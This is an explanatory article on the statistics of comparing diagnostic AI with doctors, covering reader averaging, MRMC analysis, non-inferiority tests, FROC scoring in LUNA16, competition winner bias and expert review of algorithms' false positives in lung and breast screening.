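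The panel's true ability to rank slides lies somewhere between 0.81 and 0.96, but it is hard to say where. If a pathologist's suspicion followed one bell curve for healthy slides and another of the same width for diseased ones, the area under the smooth ROC curve through the panel's operating point would be about 0.96. That figure overstates the panel's ability because it assumes that the pathologists felt a little more suspicious about the tumours they missed than about healthy slides, and someone who never noticed a tiny deposit has no suspicion to report.

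PI-CAI, the prostate MRI study, shows the effect with real ratings, because its 62 radiologists gave each patient a suspicion score from 0 to 100 as well as the usual PI-RADS categories. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reports that their mean AUC from the 0–100 scores was 0.859. Their yes-or-no calls, with 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity, would have given an AUC of only 0.736. The algorithm's AUC was 0.91, so it led by 0.05 on the 0–100 scores and would have led by 0.17 if the organisers had collected only the yes-or-no calls.

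One problem with a fine scale is that readers don't use one at work. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, point out that radiologists report a lung nodule as present or absent, and that asking them for a score out of 100 may produce results that hold only in the laboratory. Researchers can collect both kinds of answer. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, each reader gave a continuous score, used to calculate the AUC, and decided whether to recall the patient, which was used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

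A fairer check for CAMELYON16 is to plot each pathologist's operating point on the same graph as the algorithm's curve. If the point lies below the curve, the algorithm finds more disease at that pathologist's own false-positive rate, whatever scale the pathologist used. All 11 points lay below the best algorithm's curve, which is better evidence for the algorithm than the gap between 0.994 and 0.810. But the points are imprecise, because a specificity of 98.5% on 80 healthy slides means about one false alarm per pathologist.

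### The average doctor is better than the average point

Researchers usually average the readers' sensitivities and specificities to reduce the eleven points on the graph to one. This puts the doctors at a disadvantage because ROC curves bend, so the average of different points on a curve lies below it.

Suppose two doctors and an algorithm are equally good and share one ROC curve. One doctor recalls few patients and has 64% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while the other recalls patients readily and has 96% sensitivity and 60% specificity. They average 80% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. At that specificity, the algorithm's sensitivity is 89%, so it appears to beat the average doctor by nine percentage points.

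Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI used averages like this. They recommend the method researchers already use to combine studies of a diagnostic test. It treats sensitivity and specificity as linked, fits a summary ROC curve through the readers' points, and measures the area under it. They re-analysed five well-known studies this way and, for three of them, compared the area with the algorithm's AUC.

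| Task | Algorithm's AUC | Area under the doctors' summary curve (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Any abnormality on knee MRI | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays, 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the dermatologists' average point fell inside the algorithm's curve, but only four of the 22 dermatologists were worse than that average, judged by the curve's shape. The original pneumonia study reported that its algorithm was significantly better than the average radiologist, but with four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia, the interval is too wide to support that.

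The summary areas are less certain than they appear. For most of the studies, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the doctors' points by eye from published graphs. A summary curve also extends well beyond those points, so an area such as 0.97 depends partly on the shape the method assumes where there are no points. The re-analysis is good evidence that averaging understates skill, but weaker evidence that the dermatologists were better than the algorithm.

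### Readers and cases are both samples

An average AUC also needs a margin of error, because it would have been different with other doctors or other patients. Multiple-reader, multiple-case (MRMC) analysis accounts for both sources of variation, so that the conclusions can apply to doctors and patients in general.

The most widely used version rests on a model that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set it out for a study in which each reader j reads the same cases with each of two tests i, such as two kinds of scan:

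AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall level of performance.
- τᵢ is the effect of the test, which is what the study wants to measure.
- Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader, on either test.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is the extra that reader j gains or loses with test i in particular.
- εᵢⱼ is the error from having these cases and not others, plus the reader's own inconsistency.

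R, τR and ε are random, with a mean of zero. The errors are not independent, because a set of unusually hard cases lowers everyone's AUC at once. The model therefore includes three covariances: Cov1 for the same reader using different tests, Cov2 for different readers using the same test, and Cov3 for different readers using different tests. Researchers can estimate them with the jackknife, which removes one case at a time and recalculates all the AUCs. The variance of the difference between the two tests, averaged over J readers, is then

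(2/J) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Adding readers shrinks every term except the one with Cov2 and Cov3, which comes from the cases. Adding cases shrinks the error variance and the covariances but not σ²(τR), the disagreement between readers about which test suits them. So adding more of one can't fully make up for having too few of the other. Hillis and Schartz show this with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, a similar study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers, preferably more.

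Researchers can also treat the readers or the cases as fixed. This makes statistical significance easier to reach, but the result then applies only to the particular readers or cases that were fixed.

### Fitting one algorithm into the model

An algorithm is a single reader that gives the same or nearly the same answers every time, so it doesn't fit a statistical model with several readers per test. *Standalone CAD*, a chapter of an online textbook on reader-study statistics, compares three solutions using mammograms that nine radiologists and a computer-aided detection (CAD) program had read.

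The simplest is to treat the algorithm's score as a fixed number and use a t-test to ask whether the radiologists' scores differ from it. This allows for variation among radiologists but ignores variation among cases. Another is to pretend that the algorithm is a second test, and copy its ratings nine times so that each radiologist has a partner. Standard software then accepts the data. The chapter's own proposal is to treat the algorithm as one more reader, subtract its score from each radiologist's score on the same cases, and analyse the differences:

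ψⱼ = Δ + Rⱼ + εⱼ

Here ψⱼ is radiologist j's score minus the algorithm's, Δ is the average of these differences, and ε is still the random error from the choice of cases. Each difference already includes the algorithm's random error, so no copies of the algorithm are needed.

The score was the share of cancers that a reader located correctly while raising false alarms on 20% of healthy cases. The radiologists averaged 0.71 and the program 0.59. For this difference of 0.12, the t-test gave an interval of 0.08 to 0.16 and a p-value of 0.00015. The other methods are better because they also allow for how results would vary with different patients. Either one gave an interval of 0.004 to 0.23, nearly three times as wide, and a p-value of about 0.04, which barely reached significance.

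Replication and subtraction agreed almost exactly here. Subtraction has fewer quantities to estimate and avoids entering invented readers, so it is the better default.

Putting every doctor's ratings into one list and drawing one curve can lower the doctors' AUC, because they use rating scales differently. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* describes an older program, made for single readers, that forced researchers to pool ratings this way. Suppose one reader gives a diseased case 40 and a healthy case 20, and another gives the same cases 90 and 60. Each ranks them perfectly, for an AUC of 1. In the pooled list, the first reader's diseased case at 40 falls below the second reader's healthy case at 60, so one of the four pairs is wrong and the AUC drops to 0.75. The algorithm has only one scale, so its AUC doesn't drop. Treating ten readings of 100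 cases as 1,000 separate cases also makes the confidence interval much too narrow.

An MRMC analysis doesn't require every reader to read every case. PI-CAI's organisers randomly divided its 62 radiologists and 400 examinations into four blocks, and each radiologist read the 100 examinations in one block. This reduced the number of readings from 24,800 to 6,200, of which 6,174 were usable.

### Setting the algorithm to the doctors' operating point

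A hospital can learn little from a difference in AUC about what would happen to patients. Researchers therefore often adjust the algorithm's threshold to match the doctors' specificity and count the extra cancers it finds, or to match their sensitivity and count the false alarms it avoids. The PI-CAI and LUNA25 teams did this.

The same gap can sound much bigger as a relative percentage than as a number of patients. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports that PI-CAI's algorithm found 6.8% more significant cancers and produced 50.4% fewer false positives. In the reader study, that means eight or nine more of the 133 significant cancers and roughly 57 fewer false positives among the 267 men without significant cancer. Both forms are accurate, but people will remember that the algorithm halved the false positives.

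The algorithm had to match the average of 62 readers' points, which has the problem that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer describe. The effect seems small here. If the panel's average ROC curve has the bell-curve shape and an area of 0.859, a doctor on that curve with 89.4% sensitivity would have a false-positive rate of about 39% instead of the 42% that averaging gives. The algorithm would have about 46% fewer false positives than that doctor.

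A harder problem is that researchers choose the matching threshold by looking at the test cases, which a hospital can't do with next year's patients. A threshold that gives 89.4% sensitivity on 133 cancers could have a true sensitivity between about 84% and 95%. Researchers can instead fix the threshold beforehand and accept whatever sensitivity and specificity result. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, the UK comparison with original radiology reports, the predetermined threshold gave the software 95% sensitivity and 67% specificity. Such a result is harder to compare with a doctor's, but it is closer to what a buyer would get.

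### Testing for "not worse"

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that the algorithm and the doctors perform equally well and look for evidence against this. Finding none is weak evidence that they are equal, because a small study will usually find none even if they differ. In a non-inferiority test, researchers instead assume that the algorithm is worse by at least the margin, and they must collect enough evidence to reject that. The algorithm therefore passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores (algorithm minus doctors) lies above the negative of the margin. If the whole interval also lies above zero, the algorithm is superior.

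The table applies a margin of 5 percentage points to three results. The researchers used that margin for the first two. The third is for the mammography program again, at a false-positive rate of 5%, where nobody had set a margin.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short against full prostate MRI, sensitivity of 62 radiologists | −0.9 | −1.7 to 0.0 | Non-inferior |
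| PI-CAI algorithm against routine readings, specificity | −0.1 | lower end −4 | Non-inferior, not superior |
| Mammography program against nine radiologists, cancers located | −4.3 | −24 to 16 | Not shown |

The lower end for PI-CAI comes from Antoniou's news summary, *Improved Prostate Cancer Diagnosis with AI*. The mammography program did not differ significantly from the radiologists (p = 0.67), but it could have been 24 points worse. The first interval is narrow because each radiologist read both versions of the same scan, one right after the other, and gave the same PI-RADS score 91% of the time.

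The conclusion depends on the margin, and 0.05 is not obviously small. In the same PI-CAI data, the 46 experts on the panel had a mean AUC of 0.869 and the 16 non-experts 0.833, a gap of 0.036. An algorithm could fall further below the experts than the non-experts did and still be within a margin of 0.05. The UK study's 10% margin would allow a loss nearly three times the gap between these experts and non-experts. Researchers should be able to explain why a loss as large as their margin would be acceptable for patients, and the fact that other studies used the same margin is a weak reason.

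Studies often run several of these tests, and each extra test raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. The prostate MRI comparison used a Holm–Bonferroni correction for its three main outcomes, AUC, sensitivity and specificity. The smallest of the three p-values has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure.

### Scoring marks instead of patients

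The score of an algorithm that marks lesions depends on rules that the headline figure doesn't show, the first being how close a mark has to be. In LUNA16, Setio and colleagues counted a mark as a hit if its distance from the centre of a nodule was no more than the nodule's radius. A mark 3 mm off centre therefore hits a nodule 10 mm wide and misses one 5 mm wide. The miss counts against the algorithm twice, since the nodule is scored as undetected and the mark as a false positive. If the rule had been "within 5 mm", both marks would have been hits. Some of the marks that LUNA16 scored as false positives were just outside the radius of lesions that the radiologists had recorded.

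When several marks hit one nodule, only the one with the highest score counts. The organisers also kept no more than 100 marks per scan.

The false-positive axis of an FROC curve has no upper limit, so the organisers had to choose which part of the curve to score. They averaged the sensitivity at seven false-positive rates: 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 per scan. Across 888 scans, these range from 111 to 7,104 false marks. Three of the rates are below one per scan, so an algorithm that is sensitive at a strict threshold scores well. Setio and colleagues observed that differences at the low rates had a large influence on the overall scores.

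Two invented algorithms show how large that influence can be.

| False positives per scan | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Mean of all seven | Mean of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Algorithm B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

A scores higher under LUNA16's rule, but B would have scored higher if the organisers had started the average at one false positive per scan. A radiologist who wants to miss fewer nodules and doesn't mind dismissing a few false marks would probably prefer B.

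Scores also depend on what the algorithm is given to start with. LUNA16 had one track for complete systems and another in which the organisers supplied a list of suspicious spots and the algorithm only had to judge them. The best scores were 0.811 in the first track and 0.908 in the second. The supplied list contained 1,166 of the 1,186 nodules, so no entrant in the second track could detect more than 98.3% of them. Quoting 0.908 as the performance of a nodule detector would overstate what the system could do with a raw scan, because it didn't have to find the suspicious spots itself.

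### The best of many algorithms

Competitions report the winning algorithm, which wins partly because it suits the test cases. This was a particular risk in LUNA16 because the teams had the answers. They were supposed to train on nine-tenths of the scans and test on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times with a different tenth each time, so that no algorithm was tested on scans it had trained on. But a team could still try several designs and submit the best. The organisers' own research group had tested three designs on the LUNA16 data and entered the one that did best.

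Suppose 32 algorithms, the number in CAMELYON16, all have a true AUC of 0.90, and the chance selection of test cases gives each measured score a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 0.94, two standard errors above the true value. The usual 95% interval around that score will lie entirely above 0.90 more than half the time, even though the winner is no better than the others.

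Real algorithms read the same cases and tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would average 0.93. The effect shrinks further when one algorithm really is better than the rest.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give an extreme example. A program that guesses 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 such programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%, and a contest's organizers would then wrongly conclude that it could predict coin flips. They argue that contests should estimate the best entrant's true performance, which doesn't require knowing which entrant is best. They also cite a test in which other researchers built new versions of two standard image collections. Accuracy dropped by about 10%, but the ranking of the best methods stayed the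 same, so a contest can pick a good algorithm and still overstate its accuracy.

The exaggeration is too small to overturn some results. In CAMELYON16, the winner's interval of 0.983 to 0.999 implies a standard error of about 0.004, so choosing the best of 32 could account for at most about 0.01 of its lead of 0.184 over the panel. In LUNA25, Peeters and colleagues picked the winner by its AUC on all 468 external nodules and compared it with the radiologists on 300 of the same nodules. If ten finalists had been equally good, with errors correlated at 0.5, selection would have added roughly 0.02 to the winner's score. The winner led by 0.08, so it would still be ahead, but the published interval of 0.73 to 0.84 isn't adjusted for selection.

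Bonferroni correction, the usual precaution when making many comparisons, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Setio and colleagues made 30 comparisons between systems, so they required a p-value below about 0.002 (0.05/30). This keeps the chance of even one false claim of a difference below 5%. A confidence interval widened in the same way, by about 60% for 32 algorithms, will also usually contain the winner's true score.

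But the score at the middle of that interval doesn't change, so in the example above the winner's AUC would still be reported as 0.94. The correction also doesn't account for unreported attempts, such as designs that a team tried privately and dropped. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes an interval for the winner that adapts to how much bias the selection caused. The simplest remedy is to test the winner once on cases that weren't used to choose it, and LUNA25's organisers could have held back the radiologists' 300 nodules for this.

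### Which doctor the algorithm has to beat

Comparing the best algorithm with the average doctor favors the algorithm, because it sets the top performer of one group against a typical member of the other. In CAMELYON16, the best algorithm also beat the best pathologist, but 25 of the 32 algorithms were not significantly better than the panel's average. Choosing the best doctor after the scores are in overstates that doctor's skill, just as it does for a winning algorithm. A study that compares the algorithm with an outstanding reader should name that reader beforehand, or pick the reader on half the cases and do the comparison on the rest.

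Researchers least often test an algorithm against the panel's combined opinion. Doctors make different mistakes, so combining their answers can cancel some of the errors, and the same is true of algorithms. In LUNA16, averaging the probabilities from the entries in the second track gave a sensitivity above 95% at fewer than one false positive per scan, better than any single entry.

For people, the result depends heavily on how one combines them. If CAMELYON16's 11 pathologists had made their errors independently, three rules would give these results for slides with only micrometastases, the smaller deposits, and for healthy slides:

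| A slide is positive if | Micrometastasis slides found | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One given pathologist calls it positive | 38% | 98.5% |
| At least 6 of the 11 do | 21% | Nearly 100% |
| At least 2 of the 11 do | 96% | 98.9% |

A majority vote makes the panel worse at finding small deposits, because most pathologists miss most of them. If their errors were independent, requiring only two pathologists to flag a deposit would make the panel match a good algorithm. In practice, pathologists tend to find the same easy deposits and miss the same hard ones, so the gain would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Still, the average score of 11 hurried pathologists is a poor measure of what they knew collectively. The organisers had the ratings needed to calculate a combined score, which would have been a useful addition to the paper.

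There is little direct evidence on combined readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports on a study of chest X-rays with 12 observers and an older detection program. Alone, the program was worse than the worst observer, with a mean sensitivity of 35% against 46% in the range of specificities that matter in practice. As a partner, it was no better than a second person, though the best observer gained more from the program than from being paired with other people. The researcher, Schalekamp, added that the result of double reading depends heavily on which two observers are paired. A program that is worse overall can help a strong reader if it misses different things, while a weak colleague who misses the same things as the strong reader adds little.

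In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens for a radiologist and an algorithm. If a case counts as positive when either of them flags it, the pair does best when the two disagree about diseased cases, so that each catches what the other misses, and agree about healthy ones, so that their false alarms overlap. If a case counts as positive only when both flag it, the pair does best when they agree about diseased cases and disagree about healthy ones. The same reasoning applies to two doctors.

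In one of the three mammography data sets analysed, the radiologist and algorithm together beat the radiologist alone but not the algorithm alone. A study therefore needs to report the algorithm's own score alongside the doctor's score and their combined score. Without it, a hospital can't know whether the doctor contributed anything.

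## Showing the algorithm's false positives to experts

Experts can review an algorithm's false positives to find real lesions that the answer key lacks, and this is most worth doing when the algorithm is good. Suppose the radiologists who made a key overlooked 100 lung nodules, and two algorithms each mark 70 of them. The weaker algorithm also marks 2,630 blood vessels and other harmless structures, so fewer than 3% of its 2,700 false positives are errors in the key. The stronger one marks only 150 harmless structures, so nearly a third of its 220 false positives are errors in the key. A researcher who checked 50 of the weaker algorithm's false positives would probably find one or two real nodules and might decide that the key was good enough. But the same key would make the stronger algorithm's false-alarm rate look almost 50% higher than it really is.

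### What the marks turn out to be

False positives include real lesions missing from the answer key, harmless structures that look like lesions, and real abnormalities of a kind the study doesn't cover. A few are on a lesion in the key, but too far from its centre to count as a hit.

Setio and colleagues found that most of the genuine false alarms on the lung scans in LUNA16 were large vessels, scar tissue, abnormalities of the spine and structures in the middle of the chest. Motion and noise in the scan caused others. Interstitial lung disease, which inflames or scars the lung tissue, causes irregular patches that the software may mark many times on one scan, even when the disease is mild. A radiologist would want to know about those patches, so whether the marks are a nuisance depends on what the hospital wants the software to do.

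Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed count for breast screening in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. They ran a commercial program on the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Two radiologists then went through the program's 420 marks together and recorded what was under each one.

| What the program had marked | Marks | False positives | Share false |
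|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 121 | 29 | 24% |
| Asymmetry or locally denser tissue | 102 | 99 | 97% |
| Distorted tissue | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Microcalcifications (fine specks of calcium) | 121 | 105 | 87% |
| Macrocalcifications (coarser specks) | 33 | 33 | 100% |
| Nothing visible | 23 | 23 | 100% |

Only 23 of the 304 false positives were on tissue where the radiologists saw nothing unusual. The program had usually marked something real but wrongly treated it as suspicious.

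A Norwegian study found much the same with two other programs. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 mammograms that both programs had ranked in the top 5% for risk, although the women were not diagnosed with cancer in the next six years. Calcifications alone accounted for 72% of one program's marks and 68% of the other's. Only about 15% of the calcifications were of a typically benign type. Most were small and hazy, which makes them harder to dismiss on sight.

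### The LUNA16 review

Setio and colleagues reviewed the false positives of their combination of several entries. They set its threshold so that it allowed one false positive for every four scans, or 222 across all 888. At that threshold, the combination found 93.7% of the 1,186 nodules in the key.

Research scientists first removed obviously wrong marks, such as those on vessels, ribs or the diaphragm. The team then discarded marks close to a lesion the original radiologists had recorded but outside its radius. Most of those lesions were not nodules. That left 127 marks. Four expert readers judged them independently, with a tool for measuring size, and classified each as a nodule of at least 3 mm, a smaller nodule or a false positive. Setio and colleagues reused the verdicts of four radiologists who had already judged some of the marks in an earlier study.

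| Experts who called the mark a nodule of at least 3 mm | Marks | Share of the 222 | False positives per scan without these marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 108 | 49% | 0.13 |
| At least two | 91 | 41% | 0.15 |
| At least three | 69 | 31% | 0.17 |
| All four | 41 | 18% | 0.20 |

Six of the other 19 marks were nodules under 3 mm in the experts' opinion, which leaves 13 that they rejected outright.

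Most of the overlooked nodules were small or faint. Some were ground-glass nodules, which appear on a scan as a hazy patch instead of a solid spot. Setio and colleagues suggest that the original radiologists may have missed others because the scan contained several nodules, or because the nodule was part of a larger abnormality, such as a fluid-filled area of lung.

The original key required three of four radiologists to agree, so the fairest correction uses the same rule, which adds 69 nodules to the key. The system had found about 1,111 of the 1,186 original nodules (93.7%). It also found all 69 new ones, because the experts reviewed only locations it had marked, so its sensitivity rises to 1,180 out of 1,255 (94.0%). Its false positives fall from 222 to 153, or from 0.25 to 0.17 per scan.

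Sensitivity hardly changes because 69 nodules are a small addition to an answer key of 1,186, but they made up nearly a third of the false positives.

LUNA16 ignores doubtful lesions and nodules under 3 mm. Applying that rule would also remove the 39 marks that only one or two experts accepted and the six small nodules, leaving 108 false positives, or 0.12 per scan, about half the reported rate. Excluding marks that fell just outside a recorded lesion would lower the rate again, but Setio and colleagues don't report how many there were.

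This correction works only near the threshold that the experts reviewed. At one false positive per scan, the system has 888 false positives, and the experts saw only the highest-scoring ones. Five of the seven false-positive rates in LUNA16's overall score are above 0.25 per scan, so most of that score can't be corrected from this review.

### An earlier review of the same scans

The verdicts that Setio and colleagues reused came from *Computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules* (Jacobs, van Rikxoort and colleagues, 2015), which tested three older programs on the same 888 scans. Jacobs and colleagues reviewed the false positives of the best program, a commercial prototype called Herakles, whose maker helped to fund the study. The two reviews share some of their evidence, so their counts of missed nodules shouldn't be added together.

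Herakles ran at a much looser threshold and produced 2,720 false positives, or 3.1 per scan. Jacobs and colleagues counted a nodule as real only if all four original radiologists had marked it as a nodule of at least 3 mm, so 1,612 of the false positives were at spots where at least one of those radiologists had recorded something. The other 1,108 were at spots where none of them had. A research scientist removed the obvious errors from these 1,108, and four chest radiologists independently judged the remaining 269.

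All four radiologists accepted 45 marks as nodules of at least 3 mm, or 4% of the marks at spots where nobody had recorded anything. At least one radiologist accepted 177. In LUNA16, all four experts accepted 18% of the marks. The newer system was better and used a stricter threshold, so a larger share of its false positives were errors in the answer key.

Of the 45 overlooked nodules, 36 were under 6 mm, compared with about a third of the nodules that all four original radiologists had marked. An experienced radiologist rated 32 of the 45 as fairly subtle or worse, and 18 were attached to a vessel, a fissure or the lining of the lung, where it is easy to mistake a nodule for part of the structure beside it. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the original radiologists had looked only at cross-sections of the chest, without the front and side views that might have helped them tell a nodule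 from a vessel.

Ten of the nodules were calcified, which usually means a nodule is harmless, and only two were larger than 8 mm. So the software found nodules that four radiologists missed, but probably very few cancers.

The reviewers disagreed more about size than about whether a mark was on a nodule. All four called 169 of the 269 marks nodules of some size, but all four judged only 45 to be at least 3 mm. One radiologist put 153 marks in that category and another put 84. When many of the nodules are about 3 mm wide, a difference of a fraction of a millimetre in measurement determines whether one is included in the answer key.

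Adding to the key the 45 nodules that everyone had missed raised Herakles's sensitivity from 82% to 83% and lowered its false positives from 3.1 to 3.0 per scan. The rate fell much further, to 1.0, when Jacobs and colleagues also ignored marks on the doubtful lesions.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) later reported a similar review of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to compare image-recognition models. The review covered all 676 apparent mistakes that one leading model of the time had made on 20,000 test pictures. When the model had given an answer that no earlier model had given, all five reviewers first judged it alone, then discussed any picture on which they weren't unanimous and took a majority vote. Sometimes one reviewer had noticed evidence that the rest had missed. The reviewers confirmed that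 one plain yellow car was a taxi by recognising a bridge behind it and looking up that city's taxis. Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model was right, the label was wrong or the picture was too ambiguous to judge. About 40% of the remaining 378 were errors that anyone who knew the categories would find obvious. Like the lung studies, this review covered only the answers that had been scored as wrong.

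### False positives that later became cancers

An expert panel's verdict is still an opinion about an image. Breast screening can provide stronger evidence because the same women return every two or three years, and some of them develop a cancer at a spot that software had marked on an earlier mammogram.

*Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports on a study, led by Suzanne van Winkel at Radboud University, of 42,236 examinations. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening visits, made up 9.9% of the software's correct detections, compared with 1.3% for a pair of radiologists. For cancers diagnosed later still, the figures were 11.7% and 1.7%. If the software's two percentages have the same denominator, about a fifth of its correct detections would have been classed as false positives in a study that counted only the cancers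 found at that screening visit.

The radiologists' low figures don't show that they are worse at spotting early cancers. If radiologists recall a woman who has cancer, doctors usually diagnose it straight away, so it never becomes an interval cancer. The software had only run on old images and nobody had acted on its marks, so a cancer it marked could still become an interval cancer.

A later cancer confirms the software's mark only if the mark was in the right place. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), a study of women who had had breast surgery or had clips left from a biopsy, the software gave a raised score to 10 of 18 mammograms that came before an interval cancer. It had marked the cancer in three of the ten and a different part of the breast in the other seven. In RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast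 cancers*, the researcher Dr. Bahl warns that counting such examinations as detections may inflate the software's sensitivity.

The large multicentre study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that the software flagged 25.0% of the mammograms that came before an interval cancer. Of those flags, 58.1% were on the exact lesion, so the software had located about 15% of the interval cancers in advance. It had also located about 13% of the cancers found at the next screening visit, three years later.

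Experts can't always confirm these early marks, even when they know the outcome. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, studied 61 women with cancers found by the Norwegian screening programme. For each woman, at least one of two AI programs had ranked both previous mammograms in the top 10% for risk. On the mammograms from four years before diagnosis, one program had marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of its 43 cases and the other in 27 of its 47.

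Two radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear then looked at those mammograms. They classified 89% of the correctly marked ones as negative or as showing only a non-specific sign that would probably not justify a recall. In about half, they saw nothing at the site.

A panel that reviewed those marks when the mammograms were new would have confirmed nearly all of them as false positives. It isn't clear that the panel would have been wrong, because the software may have picked up cancers that only it could detect, or it may have marked tissue where a cancer had yet to start. The 61 women also came from a group chosen because they developed cancer. In the same programme, just under 90% of the mammograms in the top 5% of risk scores belonged to women without cancer, so a high score alone is a poor reason to recall someone.

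Experts have the same difficulty with interval cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) covers 46 of them, using mammograms that show the breast in thin layers. Radiologists who knew about the cancers saw no sign of them on 19 of the earlier scans and judged that eight cancers had obviously been missed. The software had given 17 of the 46 its highest risk score.

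Given these studies, expert acceptance of a mark is more informative than expert rejection for early breast cancer. If several experts accept a mark, there is at least something visible there. If they reject it, only follow-up can show whether the software had detected a cancer too early for them to recognise.

### Who screens the marks

Having someone remove the obvious errors first saves the experts a lot of time. In Jacobs and colleagues' review, one research scientist with five years' experience of nodule software removed 839 of the 1,108 marks, leaving 269 for each radiologist to read. Any real nodule among the 839 was still counted as a false positive.

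The radiologists' verdicts suggest that the screening was strict. For 250 of the 269 marks (93%), at least one radiologist called the mark a nodule of some size. In LUNA16, the figure was 114 of 127 (90%). Since the experts accepted almost every mark they saw, the discarded marks probably included some borderline nodules too.

The researchers could check this by adding a random sample of the discarded marks to the experts' list. If the radiologists rejected all of 80 such marks, the true share of nodules among the discards would probably be below about 4%, which could still mean up to about 30 nodules among 839. A sample of 300 would lower the limit to about 1%, or eight nodules. For a list as short as LUNA16's, it would be simpler to skip the screening. At one minute per mark, an expert could judge all 222 in under four hours.

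### What the reviewers know

Reviewers judge an algorithm's marks differently when they have previous images. In Martiniussen and colleagues' review of the 120 high-scoring mammograms without cancer, the two radiologists had previous images for half the cases. They scored 93% of those cases as normal, but only 58% of the cases without previous images. In the Norwegian programme, a score above normal from either radiologist sends the mammogram to a consensus meeting. So these reviewers, who knew that none of the women had cancer, would have sent 25 of the 60 cases without previous images to a consensus meeting.

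A reviewer who has only one lung scan has the same problem. A nodule that has stayed the same size for years is probably harmless, and a spot that disappeared within a month may have been an infection. Researchers who have later scans should use them, because they can show what a mark was more reliably than a fourth opinion on the same image.

It also matters whether the reviewers know that software made the marks. Sossavi and colleagues tested this with four radiologists, who acted as second readers and could confirm, dismiss or add to a first reader's marks. The first reader was sometimes the program and sometimes another radiologist, but the marks looked the same on the screen. The researchers told the second readers who had made the marks in half of the cases, chosen at random. The second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when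 they didn't. Knowing the source made them more critical, which improved their decisions overall.

The reviewers also dismissed 13 correct marks, all made by the program. They knew the source of seven and not of the other six, so knowing the source doesn't explain the mistakes. Most of the marks were on small masses or subtle asymmetries, which a reviewer is likely to dismiss no matter who points them out.

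In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening trial, radiologists met to discuss every mammogram that the software or either of two radiologists had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the software alone, against 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the software had cancer, against 3.4% of those flagged by the radiologist. About one in 100 of the software's flags therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, against about one in 200 of the single radiologist's. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a fourfold gap for invasive cancers, 13% against 3%.

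The radiologists may have distrusted the software, or the software may have made many mistakes that were easy to dismiss. The trial's researchers planned to look for missed cancers among the dismissed cases once enough time had passed. Until then, the recall rates can't show whether the radiologists dismissed too many cases.

Reviewers who don't know whether a mark came from software or a person can't let that influence their judgment of it. Hiding the source is hard when all the marks come from software, as they did in both lung reviews. Researchers would need to mix in marks made by people and display them in the same way.

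### Mixing in decoys

Pointing at a spot can also make a reviewer too ready to accept it. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the second readers, who were experienced radiologists, upheld about half (201 of 394) of the false-positive first readings made by the software and radiologists combined. Some of those findings may have been suspicious enough to justify a recall, though, and four in ten of the women had cancer, which makes any reader more cautious.

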